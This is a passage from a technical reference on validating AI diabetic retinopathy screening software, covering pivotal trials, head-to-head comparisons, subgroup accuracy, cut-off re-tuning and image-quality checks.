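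The software flagged every participant at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 with proliferative disease. At least 24 of the 25 people it missed were therefore at level 35, the lowest level that counts as mtmDR. In a separate consistency test, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. Five of the 240 image sets were unreadable, and one of the other 235 gave a result that differed from the rest for that person.

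The trial gives good evidence that staff with four hours of training, using one camera model and one locked version of the software, can find most mtmDR in American adults who have diabetes and no eye symptoms.

### What the IDx-DR trial left untested

The trial excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone already diagnosed with macular oedema, severe or proliferative retinopathy, or a blocked retinal vein. It also excluded people who had received laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery. These exclusions suit a screening test, but they remove many of the people with the most damaged eyes. The trial therefore did not test how the software performs in people with symptoms, who may be the most tempted to try a screening tool.

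Some groups were too small to judge accuracy within them. About 7% of the 819 participants had type 1 diabetes, and only 12 were Asian, which at the trial's overall prevalence would mean about three cases of mtmDR. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but three cases are too few to detect one among Asian participants.

Of the 73 people who completed the procedures but dropped out of the analysis, 48% had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the missing group and 28% of the analysed group. The paper reports no significant difference in race, although chance would rarely produce a gap that wide between groups of these sizes. A clinic with many older patients or many Black patients might therefore get usable results less often than the headline 96%.

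Of the 73 people, 40 had no reading-centre grade, so nobody knows whether the software was right about them. Abràmoff and colleagues tested the worst case by assuming that it was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but its lower bound of 76.7% was still above the trial's 75% minimum. The FDA summary gives 40 people without a grade and 33 without a software result in one passage, but 35 and 38 in another.

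The trial also could not show whether patients with a positive result would go to an eye doctor, because the clinics never saw the disease results. It did not test the FDA's assumption that repeat screening would catch cases the software missed, since each person had only one screening visit.

### Four products compared

Trials of three other products, like IDx-DR's, used newly or minimally trained operators and a reading-centre reference standard. EyeArt's figures in the table come from the FDA (2023) clearance summary for an update. The AEYE-DS figures come from an August 2026 paper by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues and, for the first trial, from Innolitics' reprint of the FDA documents. The FDA (2026) cleared iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR on 2 July 2026. Companies write the clearance summaries that the FDA publishes.

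| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-1 | AEYE-2 | AEYE-3 | iPredict-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 900 (819 analysed) | 942 (655 eligible for analysis) | 531 (462 analysed) | 317, all from AEYE-1 | 362 | 922 (871 analysed) |
| Camera | Topcon NW400, table-top | Canon CR-2 AF or CR-2 Plus AF, table-top | Topcon NW400, table-top | Optomed Aurora, handheld | Optomed Aurora, handheld | iCare DRSPlus |
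| Images per eye | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed dilation for the software | 24% | 13% of eyes | 12% | About 10% | 10% | None dilated |
| Reference standard | Three graders, majority vote; photographs, with OCT as a second analysis | Two graders and an adjudicator; photographs only | Three graders, majority vote; photographs, with OCT as a second analysis | As AEYE-1 | As AEYE-1 | Three graders, majority vote, adjudication if all differ; photographs and OCT |
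| With mtmDR | 198 people | 188 eyes | 57 people | About 37 people | About 40 people | 215 people, including some with ungradable reference images |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 94.4% (90.8–97.6) | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 92% (79–97) | 93% (80–97) | 85.6% (80.3–89.7) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 86.3% (83.8–88.7) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) | 94% (90–96) | 89% (85–92) | 91.8% (89.4–93.6) |
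| Unreadable | 3.9% | 2.7% of eyes | 0.9% | 0.7% | About 1% | 0.9% |

It is tempting to rank the products by their sensitivity, but the trials counted different things.

**EyeArt** reports one result per eye, while the other products report one per person. A person gets a clear result only if both eyes are clear, so a per-eye specificity of 86.3% would become 74.5% per person if errors in the two eyes were unrelated, and would stay at 86.3% if errors always occurred in both eyes together. The true figure lies between the two. EyeArt's reference standard also left out OCT depth scans, so the software was not marked wrong for missing swelling that only those scans could reveal.

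EyeArt's analysis included 655 people after several exclusions. Eyenuk designed the trial before any comparable product was on the market and later narrowed the analysis to the product's intended users, using criteria set in advance. It removed 122 people enrolled at retina clinics, 96 with retinopathy already on their records and 24 who were under 22. Another 27 had failed the original criteria and 18 had not completed the procedures. Only 45 people were enrolled consecutively at primary-care clinics that were not seeking high-risk patients, and this group best represents routine screening. The software flagged all 11 of their diseased eyes, but the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 74%.

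**AEYE-DS** has the highest sensitivity among the products that report one result per person, but that figure is based on far fewer cases. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report more than 1,200 patients across their trials, but the trials included only about 900 separate people. The total counts 317 people twice because AEYE-2 rephotographed part of the AEYE-1 group with a handheld camera. The paper gives only percentages for the handheld trials, so the table shows the case counts that fit those percentages.

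Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also write that the results exceeded the performance goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. The measured values did so in all three trials, but the lower confidence bounds did so only in AEYE-1. The lower bound for sensitivity was 79% in AEYE-2 and 80% in AEYE-3, and the lower bound for specificity in AEYE-3 was 85%. Neither of these handheld trials would have passed the test that AEYE-1 passed. The likely cause is the small number of cases, since the measured sensitivity barely changed. The FDA (2024) nevertheless cleared the software for use with the handheld camera.

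The paper presents AEYE-DS as more sensitive than IDx-DR on the same camera, at 93% against 86–87%. With 57 cases in one trial and 198 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups also differed, because IDx sought out people with high blood sugar and AEYE Health did not. Only a trial that ran both programs on the same patients could show which is better.

**iPredict-DR** had the lowest sensitivity, but iHealthScreen counted patients as having the disease when the reading centre could not grade their images. If the software did not flag one of these patients, the result counted as a miss. iHealthScreen mentions this rule in arguing that the results support clearance, but its summary does not give the number of patients affected, so the effect on sensitivity is unknown. With 20 such patients, for example, sensitivity among people with confirmed disease would be 89%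 if the software flagged 10 of them and 84% if it flagged all 20.

The summary also includes ETDRS level 20, which is mild retinopathy, in the definitions of both a positive and a negative reference result. This is probably a drafting error, because elsewhere the company treats mild disease as negative. The summary reports eight unreadable results among the 871 people, yet the positive and negative results add up to 871, so the company must have counted the eight as one or the other. Referring patients with unreadable results to a specialist is sensible, but a referral for that reason does not mean the system detected disease.

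The FDA also requires companies to show how much results vary between operators and cameras. Overall agreement between operators was 98% for AEYE-DS with a table-top camera, 95% with a handheld one, 91% for iPredict-DR and 90% for EyeArt's mtmDR result. The groups were small, from 21 people for the handheld AEYE-DS to 50 for iPredict-DR, and some companies compared eyes while others compared people. The studies differ too much to rank the products, but they show that some patients' results depend on who took the photograph.

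### What a company must fix before the first patient

A company that can make choices after seeing its results can usually find flattering numbers, so four things need to be settled in advance.

IDx hired another company to guard the locked version of its software. That company held the images and results, did all maintenance, and denied IDx access until the data were final. This is stricter than a promise not to change anything, because a maker can easily alter software on its own server without outsiders noticing.

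AEYE Health could rely on the single-image analysis of its first trial, even though the two-image analysis missed the specificity goal, because the primary objective already specified one image from each eye. If the objective had left this open, choosing the better of the two analyses would have made an inadequate program more likely to pass.

**The analysis plan** names the primary outcome, the statistical test, the people included in the analysis and any correction for how the trial recruited them. IDx's plan called for one-sided tests of sensitivity and specificity, and the trial would succeed only if it passed both. Nobody analysed the data partway through. The plan corrected specificity for the recruitment of high-risk people but not sensitivity, because that recruitment was meant to bring in more severe cases. The reported sensitivity may therefore be too high for a lower-risk clinic,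 where more of the cases will be mild ones that the software tends to miss.

**Missing results.** A person can lack a result from the software, the reading centre or both. If the reading centre could not grade an eye, EyeArt's analysis left the eye out, IDx left the person out but also reported a worst case, and iHealthScreen counted the person as diseased. Each rule is defensible, but they give different percentages from the same data, so a company that chose its rule after seeing the data could choose the most favourable one. Images that the software rejects raise further problems, which belong with image quality.

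Locking the software causes difficulty later because companies keep improving it. IDx-DR version 2.3 added a new image-quality check, and its maker tested the update on stored images from the original trial. According to Innolitics, sensitivity was 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the old version, and specificity was 90.1%, compared with 89.5%. The share of people who got a result fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.2%. For its own update, Eyenuk reran the images from its original trial and also recruited a new group to test an additional camera, analysing 171 of them.

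Running new software on a trial's stored images is quick and allows a direct comparison, but it cannot fully test a new quality check. During the trial, operators retook photographs when the old check rejected them. A new check would have rejected different photographs, and nobody knows what those retakes would have looked like. Reusing a trial's images also makes them a weaker test, because developers learn which patients their software gets wrong and may adjust it to fit those cases.

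### What a published study should report

The main checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy is STARD 2015, which has 30 items. Under it, authors should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and explain why they chose it. They should separate cut-offs fixed in advance from those explored afterwards, say how they handled missing and indeterminate results, and show how many participants dropped out at each stage. They should also include a table of the test's results against the reference standard's, like the two-by-two tables earlier in this reference.

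STARD-AI, published in 2025, adapts the checklist for software that learns from data, with 18 new or modified items. Its items cover how the datasets were collected and handled, how the AI system works and was evaluated, and whether it may be biased against particular groups. Readers of a study of a retinal program should be able to find out which images trained it, whether any came from the clinics that later tested it, which version ran in the trial and how accuracy varied between groups of patients.

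The published evidence on the four products meets these requests unevenly. EyeArt's clearance summary includes full tables covering the eyes that neither the software nor the reading centre could grade, so anyone can recalculate its percentages under a different rule. Abràmoff and colleagues describe how they trained their detectors, and they published the protocol and statistical plan with the paper. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues include a diagram of who dropped out and report the main exclusions. However, they describe AEYE-DS's components but not its training images, and they call the trial data proprietary.

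A checklist improves what authors disclose but not how well they designed the study. A study that used one tired grader as its reference standard could satisfy every item if the authors disclosed this.

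## External validation on new patients, cameras and clinics

A pivotal trial's figures hold only for the conditions of that trial, so other clinics need evidence that the accuracy carries over to their own patients and cameras. External validation means testing a finished program on patients, clinics or cameras that were not used to build it. These tests vary greatly in difficulty.

### Four levels of testing

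The easiest test is internal validation on a held-out split. Developers train the program on part of their own image collection and score it on the rest. This shows whether the program has learned general patterns or only memorised its training images. But the held-out images come from the same cameras, clinics and graders, so a good score is weak evidence that the program will work elsewhere. Developers who split the collection by image instead of by patient also inflate the score, because one person's right eye may be in the training set and the left eye in the test set.

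Testing on a different public dataset brings in new cameras and graders, but the public collections come from only a few regions, and fewer than 20% include patients' demographic details, according to Retinal Physician. Developers may also have trained on them. The makers of RetCAD, a program sold in Europe, trained it partly on the public Messidor collections, as Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) note in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*. A good score on Messidor would therefore be weak evidence of how well RetCAD works on new patients.

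To test a program at a different clinic, researchers usually run it on images that a working service has stored, ideally from every patient in a given period. They can cover hundreds of thousands of people this way. But staff took the photographs before the software was run, so they couldn't retake the ones it rejected.

A prospective test in the place of use removes that limitation. Local staff photograph new patients, and the program reads the images as they arrive. Only this kind of test exposes problems with the room, the power supply or the internet connection. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncontrolled lighting and power problems left 26% of images ungradable in northern India. Darkrooms and other changes raised the gradable share to 95.6%.

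### Why accuracy changes from place to place

The specificity of EyeCheckup, a Turkish program, differed widely between two studies. *Head to head comparison of diagnostic performance of three non-mydriatic cameras* (Doğan, Bilgin and colleagues, 2024) tested a locked version at a university diabetes clinic in Antalya and found a specificity for mtmDR of 96–97% on all three cameras. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested EyeCheckup and seven other programs on stored images from the English screening programme. EyeCheckup detected 95.8% of people with referable disease but flagged 60% of those without it, a specificity of 40%.

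Part of the gap arises because the English team counted any sign of retinopathy or an unreadable image as positive, since it wanted software that would pass doubtful cases to human graders. But EyeCheckup also flagged 51% of the people in whom English graders saw no retinopathy. The patients and cameras probably explain much of the rest. The Turkish team excluded anyone who had had cataract surgery or whose eye was too cloudy to photograph well, while the English images came from everyone who attended. The developers had also added training images from the same Turkish hospital's eye clinic, taken with the same three cameras.

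**Camera.** Doğan and colleagues found a sensitivity for mtmDR of 95.7% with a Canon table-top camera, 95.2% with a Topcon one and 90.5% with the handheld Optomed Aurora. These figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover 704 people for the Canon, 585 for the Topcon and 875 for the Aurora. The developers had optimised the program for all three models, so the study does not show how it would perform with other cameras.

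Dilation can matter even when the camera stays the same. In IDx-DR's American trial, which allowed dilation, 96% of people with a reading-centre grade got a result. Poschkamp and colleagues used the same program at a German diabetes centre, with the same Topcon camera model for nearly all patients, but did not dilate pupils for the photographs. Only 67% of their 1,716 patients got a result. Dilation may not explain the whole difference, because the German patients had lived with diabetes for 17 years on average and half had type 1.

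The number of images and the area they cover also vary. IDx-DR needs two pictures of each eye, and 35 of the German patients had only some of these. RetCAD accepts one to eight images per eye and can assess a person from a single eye. A clinic that takes only the macula-centred picture will miss damage that appears only in the picture centred on the optic nerve.

A program's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of disease severity among patients, even if it detects each grade equally well everywhere. In the English test, a program called MONA detected 80% of people who had mild retinopathy with damage at the macula and about 98% of people with more advanced retinopathy. Its overall sensitivity was 84% because the milder group made up 76% of referable cases. At the same detection rates, its sensitivity would be 89% in a hospital clinic where the milder group made up half of referable cases.

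Other eye diseases affect specificity. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (2024), Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues found that the most common causes of false positives were other retinal problems, such as age-related macular degeneration and blocked retinal veins. Sending these patients to a specialist may well help them, but the study counted these referrals as errors.

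ETDRS level 35 counts as more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR) in the United States but as mild retinopathy in England, where graders refer the patient only if the macula is also affected. If the software flags a person at level 35 with a healthy macula, the result is therefore correct in an American trial but a false positive in an English test. Kubin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one European grading scale and 68% under the international scale, while its specificity barely changed (84% and 86%).

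### Many programs, the same images

A head-to-head test removes most of these differences by giving every program the same images and the same reference standard. The remaining differences come from the programs and their cut-offs.

Retinal Physician reports that an early comparison at two US Veterans Affairs centres, published in 2021, ran seven programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Most programs did no better than human graders. The study did not name the products, and the versions it tested are now at least five years old, so clinics cannot use its figures to judge the products sold today.

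#### Chandigarh

Duggal and colleagues invited five companies with cloud-based programs to take part in a test on 250 people with diabetes, at a hospital clinic and a primary health centre in the Chandigarh area. An optometrist photographed the patients' retinas with a low-cost camera, without dilating their pupils, and uploaded the images to the companies' systems. One company declined. Another, whose program had FDA approval, dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity.

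Three programs completed the test. The abstract gives their sensitivity as 60–80% and their specificity as 14–96%, but the discussion gives the highest sensitivity as 97.7%, which fits the study's other figures. The most sensitive program found 130 of the 133 eyes with retinopathy but also flagged 301 of the 351 without it, so it was close to useless for deciding whom to refer. The program the team chose for its clinics found 91 of the 133 and wrongly flagged 14 of the 351.

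The three programs reported different things, so the team scored them on the only question they had in common, whether an eye had any retinopathy. This target made the test harder than a pivotal trial, because a program designed to ignore mild disease is marked wrong for doing so. The results therefore don't show how many people needing referral each program would have missed. They do show that three web services could disagree about most of the healthy eyes when given the same photographs.

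#### Finland

Kubin and colleagues tested 21 programs on images of 156 people, taken with the Optomed Aurora camera without dilating their pupils. The first 106 were consecutive patients at a mobile screening unit. The team added 50 people from a hospital eye clinic to include more severe retinopathy and other retinal diseases. Two retina specialists graded the images, and each company used its own cut-off.

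Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 13% to 97% and averaged 78%, while specificity ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 81%. The five best programs averaged 84% sensitivity and 91% specificity, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results, so some may have ranked highly by chance. With so few patients, one program's figure could easily be off by several percentage points, though chance can't explain a sensitivity of 13%. A program might have a sensitivity that low if it had not been trained on images from this camera, or if its cut-off was set for much more severe disease.

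Eight of the 21 programs had a CE mark, the label a device needs for sale in the European Union. The paper identifies the programs only by letter, so a clinic can't look up the one it is thinking of buying.

#### England

The English test by Rudnicka and colleagues is much larger and names the products. The team started with every screening visit in north-east London in 2021 and 2022 and analysed 201,438 of them, from about 126,000 people. Staff had photographed each eye twice after dilating the pupils. The companies supplied software that ran on the researchers' own secure server, and the companies never saw the human grades. None of the programs had been trained on these images. The reference standard was the final grade from up to three trained graders.

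The table gives the results by ethnic group, with false positives as a share of the people without referable disease. The sensitivities exclude people whose images the human graders could not read. The "All" columns include a further 12% of visits by people of other or unknown ethnicity.

| Program | Sensitivity, all | White | Black | South Asian | False positives, all | White | Black | South Asian |
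|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 39.8% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 60.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
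| Remidio | 87.0% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 19.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 13.5% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 24.6% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

Some of the spread reflects where each company put its cut-off. NEC's program flagged nearly everyone with disease and more than two-thirds of those without it, while MONA missed more people with disease but had far fewer false positives. The cut-off alone can't explain other differences. DRISTi and Remidio had almost the same sensitivity, but DRISTi had more than twice as many false positives. EyeArt had higher sensitivity and fewer false positives than EyeCheckup.

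The choice of program would matter a great deal to a national service. Retinal Physician applied the rates to the 2.2 million people England screens each year and estimated that human graders would no longer need to review 77% of visits with the best program, but only 26% with the worst. Yet all eight had a negative predictive value above 96%, so a clinic that compared them on that figure alone would see almost no difference.

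These eight may be better than the market as a whole. The team had invited 25 companies, including Google and the makers of IDx-DR and iPredict, but most did not take part. The reasons for withdrawing included a lack of confidence that the software would perform well on the English images (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025, *Supplementary appendix*).

### Differences between groups of patients

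Few studies have enough patients to compare ethnic groups. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they needed about 200,000 visits to measure the detection of proliferative disease with similar precision in each of the three main ethnic groups. Their data include visits by people with proliferative disease from all three groups: 677 by White people, 374 by Black people and 672 by South Asian people.

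The paper concludes that performance was equitable, and the data mostly support this for advanced disease. Each program's sensitivity for moderate-to-severe or proliferative retinopathy typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Among the exceptions, DRISTi found 96.7% of White people with moderate-to-severe retinopathy and a healthy macula, but only 86.3% of the 161 Black people with the same findings.

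The gaps are wider for referable disease as a whole, mainly because programs differ on mild retinopathy with damage at the macula. Retmarker's sensitivity was 87.6% for White people and 80.3% for Black people, and DRISTi and OphtAI also had gaps of five percentage points or more. People with this milder disease are less likely to lose sight soon than people with proliferative retinopathy, but graders in England refer both groups.

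DRISTi and Retmarker flagged White people more often whether or not they had the disease, as if the programs had a lower cut-off for them. Among people without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 48% of Black people and 36% of White people. OphtAI's false-positive rates for Black and White people were nearly equal, but it found fewer of the Black people who had disease, so moving the cut-off for everyone would not close the gap.

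The published rates are not adjusted for age, and the White patients were older on average than the South Asian patients (64 against 58). Age has a large effect. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 27% of those under 30 and 66% of those aged 75 or over. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90% in the youngest group to 76% in the oldest. Cataracts, which become more common with age, may account for some of the extra false alarms among White patients. But age can't explain EyeArt's higher rate among Black patients, who were younger on average than the White patients.

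Human graders' accuracy also varies between patient groups. In two London programmes, first-level graders referred 99.4% of people under 30 who had active proliferative disease, but only 91.7% of those aged 75 or over. A fair test therefore compares the software with the existing graders within each group. Researchers could also record retinal pigmentation, because the English figures can't separate the effect of dark retinas from other differences between groups. Retinal Physician describes a score that measures pigmentation from the photograph, and the scores of different ethnic groups overlap substantially.

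### How a good average can hide a bad program

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are much more reassuring than the head-to-head tests. Chen and Chen cite one of 34 real-world studies that found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89% among gradable images. Uy, Fielding and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, pooled 15 studies that collected images prospectively and found a per-patient sensitivity of 95.3% and specificity of 92.0%.

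Both kinds of result can be true, because a group of programs can have a high average even if a few perform poorly. If 18 of 20 programs have a sensitivity of 97% and the other two have 67%, the average is 94%. A clinic that buys one of those two will miss about a third of its cases.

A clinic can't rely on the confidence interval around a pooled figure either, because it describes only the uncertainty of the average. Suppose 34 studies average 94% sensitivity, and the true sensitivity varies between clinics with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. The confidence interval for the average would run from about 91% to 97%, but the prediction interval, the range in which the next clinic's sensitivity would probably fall, would start at about 78%. The prediction interval is more useful to a clinic choosing software, and it doesn't shrink much as more studies are added.

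The studies in Uy and colleagues' meta-analysis are also easier tests of the software than they seem. The meta-analysis excluded ungradable images and accepted only reference standards in which graders read the same photographs as the software, using the grading scale on which the software had been trained. These rules make the studies comparable but remove several of the reasons software fails in a new clinic. Seven of the 15 studies came from China, five from India and three from Australia. One Chinese study supplied 40,665 of the 45,785 patients in the patient-level analysis. None of the 15 had a clearly low risk of bias.

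Publication bias probably adds to the effect. A company that expects a poor result can decline to take part, as some did in England, so its result is left out of the average. Most studies test a single program, often at a site its developers know well.

Pooled estimates still show that software can detect referable retinopathy in readable photographs across many settings, which few researchers now dispute. Chen and Chen also cite a review of 47 prospective studies in which region, dilation, image quality control, grading criteria and reference standard all affected performance. A clinic can use such findings to decide which of its own conditions to test, but it can't infer its own accuracy from the pooled figure.

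### Moving the cut-off to suit a local population

A program that performs badly in a new clinic may still give most people with the disease higher scores than people without it. In that case, the cut-off is the problem, and moving it may help. Local re-tuning means using the clinic's own patients to choose a new cut-off, without retraining the program.

In the *Supplemental Material* to a preprint on three retinal models, one model ranked patients almost equally well on images from eye clinics and from population surveys, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.97 and 0.96. With its original cut-off, however, its specificity was 87% in the surveys and only 70% in the clinics. A cut-off chosen for the clinic images raised specificity there to 91% but lowered sensitivity from 98.5% to 90.8%.

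Poschkamp and colleagues did something similar with RetCAD, which gives each eye a severity score from 0 to 5. They couldn't adjust the cut-off for IDx-DR, the other program in their study, because it reports only a category. The reference standard was an eye examination with dilated pupils, which all 1,716 patients had. At the maker's cut-off of 2, RetCAD's sensitivity for mtmDR was only 70%.

The team first looked for the cut-off with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, though a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm. They then chose a still lower cut-off by hand to catch more disease. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages. They cover the 267 people with mtmDR and the 1,351 without it who had at least one image. The referrals also include 98 people whom staff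 could not photograph.

| RetCAD cut-off | Cases found (of 267) | False alarms (of 1,351) | Patients referred (of 1,716) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2, set by the maker | 188 | 83 | 369 |
| Above 1.02, highest Youden index | 232 | 234 | 564 |
| Above 0.1, chosen by the team | 250 | 418 | 766 |

The first reduction in the cut-off produced about three extra false alarms for each extra case detected, and the second about ten. Whether the second is worthwhile depends on how many examinations local eye doctors can provide. Even the lowest cut-off would spare 55% of patients an examination. Its sensitivity would be 93.6%, slightly above the 90.2% IDx-DR achieved among the smaller group whose images it accepted.

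### Why a re-tuned program needs new patients

The German team chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same patients. The 93.6% is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, because the cut-off suits those patients' scores in particular.

The problem is clearer in a small clinic. Suppose it has 20 patients with the disease and sets the cut-off just below their lowest score. Its measured sensitivity is then necessarily 100%. For new patients from the same population, the expected sensitivity is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%, and there is a one in 20 chance that the true figure is below 86%. With 10 patients, the 86% falls to 74%. The German study had 267 cases and adjusted only one number, so its results are probably only slightly optimistic. But the researchers chose the low cut-off after looking at the results, so measuring that optimism requires new patients.

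The remedy is to choose the cut-off on one group of patients and test it unchanged on another. The German centre recruited from 2020 to 2023, so the researchers could have tuned the cut-off on the earlier patients and tested it on those from the last year. Such a test needs as many cases as any other. Poschkamp and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off once, during the initial validation, and not adjusting it during routine use.

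A retrained program needs a new test even more, because retraining can change every score. After the first test in Chandigarh, the company behind the chosen program spent four months training it to grade severity and detect macular oedema. Duggal and colleagues then tested it on 343 new patients at a community health centre in another district, with different optometrists. They report that its sensitivity for any retinopathy rose from 68% to 99.6% and its specificity fell from 96% to 64.7%.

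Those two figures are almost certainly the wrong way round. The graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the program reported it in only 124, so its sensitivity can't have been higher than 66%. Swapping the figures makes them fit the counts. If so, the retraining did not improve detection of retinopathy. The program's sensitivity for referable disease, which the first test had not measured, was 79%. The program found only about a quarter of eyes with macular oedema.

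### What an adequate external validation contains

External validation should use several sites that differ from one another and have no connection with the developer, and it should report results for each. Pooled results can hide a failure at one site. If three clinics each have 200 cases and the program finds 95%, 94% and 70% of them, the combined sensitivity is 86%, which looks acceptable. The report should also give the number of cases at each site, since a small clinic's figure may be low by chance.

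Researchers should test every camera the service will use, with the same dilation rule and number of images per eye as the service. Photographing the same people with each camera, as the Turkish team set out to do, is the most efficient design, provided that the analysis compares the cameras only on people who have results from all of them. Researchers should also test the upload. The English study ran the programs on a local server, so it could not detect errors that arise when a clinic's software shrinks or compresses a file before sending it.

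The study should enrol patients consecutively, inviting everyone who attends during a fixed period and accounting for each person, including those with no usable image. If researchers add severe cases, as the Finnish team did, they should report results for the two groups separately.

Validation studies should include enough people to judge the AI's performance in each subgroup, including age and ethnic groups, people with type 1 and type 2 diabetes, and people with cataract. Researchers should report false positives as well as sensitivity for each group, and state in advance how large a difference would count as a failure. If a group is too small to judge, they should say so.

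The software version, the cut-off and the image-quality check should all stay fixed from the first patient to the last. Researchers need either a copy that the company cannot alter, as in IDx-DR's trial, or a record of which version produced each result. The clinic should then buy the tested version with the same cut-off. Any later update needs at least a repeat of the test on stored images, and audits after adoption can detect changes that researchers could not foresee during the original study.

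The published report should name the product. It should also list the companies that withdrew and their reasons, because a program withdrawn from the study after a poor interim result may still be on sale.

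## Rejecting images that cannot be read

Most programs try to catch ungradable photographs with an image-quality gate, a set of checks that runs before the disease classifier. Without a gate, the classifier will usually give an answer for any picture, and can mistake a diseased retina for a healthy one when the photograph is too blurred to show haemorrhages. A validation study can mislead if it leaves the people whose photographs the software rejected out of its results, even if it names the product, locks the version and enrols every patient.

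### Why some eyes photograph badly

A small pupil lets in too little light and leaves parts of the picture dark. Cataract scatters the light, so vessels and small haemorrhages look hazy. Movement or poor focus blurs the picture, and glare hides patches of it. If the patient looks the wrong way, the macula or the optic nerve head falls outside the frame. A good photograph can also lose detail later, when software shrinks or compresses the file.

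Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, measured some of these causes in 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff used no eye drops and could not retake a picture once the software had rejected it. They failed to get images from 10.5% of patients, and IDx-DR rejected the images of another 26.1%. Among the 141 patients whose pupils were measured, pupil width averaged 4.3 mm in those who got a result, 3.5 mm in those whose images the software rejected and 2.7 mm in those whom staff could not photograph. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm got a result. The software also rejected the images of about 60% of the roughly 20 patients with a cataract that obscured the retina.

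Pupils shrink and lenses cloud with age, which explains much of the age difference in Hunfeld and colleagues' study. Patients who got a result averaged 46 years old, while those who did not averaged over 60. People who have had diabetes for longer also tend to be older and to have more retinopathy. Advanced disease can also spoil a photograph directly, because blood in the gel of the eye blocks the view and a damaged macula may make it hard to look steadily at a target. Staff could not get a full set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. The researchers examined each factor separately, so their figures do not show how much of this failure rate was due to the retinopathy itself and how much to age or small pupils.

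Other studies found little or no extra disease among people with unreadable images. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of a screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, followed 799 people with unreadable images who had a dilated eye examination within a year. Of these, 2.6% had proliferative disease and 2.9% had macular oedema, rates the paper describes as not substantially higher than among other patients. However, another 24% had a diagnosis code that did not specify how severe their retinopathy was. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which tested a handheld camera without dilation, 3.9% of the unreadable group had moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 5.0% of all participants.

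The German patients did show a difference. Poschkamp and colleagues, who worked at the same hospital as Hunfeld and colleagues over an overlapping period, report percentages that imply IDx-DR gave no result for 130 of the 313 people with more than mild DR (42%) and for 441 of the 1,403 without it (31%). A service therefore has to examine patients whose images cannot be read, because it cannot assume that they resemble the rest or that they are all seriously ill.

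Failure rates also vary with the person taking the photographs. In Hunfeld and colleagues' study, one nurse failed to get images from 15.8% of her patients and another from 3.3%, though the two may have seen different kinds of patient. A medical student's rejection rate fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

### The checks, in order

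The first check should be whether an image is a retinal photograph, because it makes no sense to ask for a sharper version of one that isn't. In *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, 253 (7%) of the 3,514 images sampled from a collection taken with handheld cameras were not retinal photographs. Public uploads are likely to be even more varied.

Software can check whether the required area is visible by looking for the optic nerve head, the macula and the main vessels in their expected positions. Human graders follow similar rules. In northern India, Duggal and colleagues required at least 80% of the image to be visible, with a clear view of the vessels as far as their third branching.

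People fail this check more often when a program requires more pictures. If each picture had a 95% chance of passing and the chances were independent, 90% of people would pass with one picture per eye and 81% with two. The real gap is smaller because patients with one bad picture often have several.

IDx-DR's 1,000-pixel minimum for a picture covering 45 degrees comes from a requirement of at least 22 pixels per degree of retina, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reprints. Pixels per degree is a more useful measure than image size, because a 1,000-pixel image covering 100 degrees has only 10 pixels per degree and would fail. One degree spans roughly 0.3 mm of retina, so at the minimum resolution a microaneurysm 50 micrometres wide is about four pixels across. An image that meets the minimum may still lack detail, because enlarging a small file adds pixels without adding detail.

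The check for adequate focus and exposure has to measure whether fine structures are visible, because an image with many pixels can still be blurred.

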